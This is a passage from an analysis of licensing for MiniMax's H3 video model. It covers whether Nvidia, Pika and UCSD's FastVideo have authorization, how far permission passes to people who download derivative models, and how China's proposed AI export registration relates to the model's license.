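Nvidia and Pika are American companies, so the standard license doesn't cover work they do on H3 in the US. 江 reports that MiniMax authorized the Nvidia-related project, but doesn't give the terms or the price.

The article is less clear about Pika. It first says that "Nvidia and other related projects" involve authorization, which could include Pika, but its later description of the licensing arrangement names only the Nvidia-related project. Pika has good reason to get permission, since it sells a service connected with H3 Flex and published the model under a name that includes "H3". It may well have done so without announcing it.

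FastVideo is a similar case. The Hao AI Lab at the University of California San Diego started the project, according to 江, who doesn't mention whether it has authorization. The Community License has no known exception for universities, so an American lab needs permission just as a company does.

Even if MiniMax authorized a project, its permission doesn't automatically extend to people who download the result. Any permission Nvidia has could cover only its own researchers, or it could let them pass on rights to H3 along with their LoRA. A company in Munich that wants to use Open-H3-Regenerate-2K should assume it needs its own authorization unless the project's license includes rights to H3.

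江 suggests that a large company would pay for weights it could download for free because it gets clear legal permission and may also want technical support, help with deployment, or a customized model. Allowing a free alternative to its own 2K module could reduce MiniMax's API sales, but MiniMax also benefits because H3 becomes more useful to everyone who runs it locally and gets a faster 2K process for Nvidia's chips.

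### China's export registration is a separate permission

On October 16, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including large models and agents, to the country's list of technologies under export bans or restrictions. Companies would have to register before exporting anything on the list. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two companies had completed the registration within a week. The source was Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, which said they had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights".

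The registration means that the Chinese government doesn't object to MiniMax releasing or licensing its models abroad. Permission to use H3 still has to come from MiniMax, so the registration doesn't change what a studio in Chicago is allowed to do.

Yuyuan Tantian didn't say which of MiniMax's models the registration covered, at least in the passage that Stan quotes. The draft rules have three thresholds for large models, and H3 is far below the first two:

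| Threshold | H3 |
|---|---|
| More than 2 trillion parameters | 33 billion in the main network, about one-sixtieth of the threshold |
| More than 10²⁶ floating-point operations in training | Very unlikely, since it would take nearly 40 million hours of 768p video by the rough estimate used for the EU's rules |
| Capability among the top ten in the world | Possible, if video models have their own ranking |

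The third threshold is the relevant one for H3, which ranked first in image-to-video with sound on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard in late October. But the registration may have mattered more for MiniMax's language models, because the company had been planning one with 2.7 trillion parameters, which would exceed the first threshold.

The timing is also odd, because MiniMax completed its registration under draft rules that were open for public comment until November 15. It had published H3's weights in August, before the ministries proposed the rules. The News International's *China clears DeepSeek and MiniMax for global AI deployment* (2026) adds that the commerce ministry promised simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that Beijing doesn't want to stop most releases of this kind.

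The Chinese draft and MiniMax's license both treat hosted access more leniently than the transfer of a model. Stan reports that the proposed controls don't cover APIs and apps. Beijing has a different reason, which is to keep strategic technology in China.

If H3 falls under the new rules, the registration could make it easier for MiniMax to authorize American companies. The Nvidia-related project came out six days after Yuyuan Tantian's post, but no report connects the two, and the researchers must have started work well before the post. The registration didn't change the standard license, which still excluded the four territories in November.
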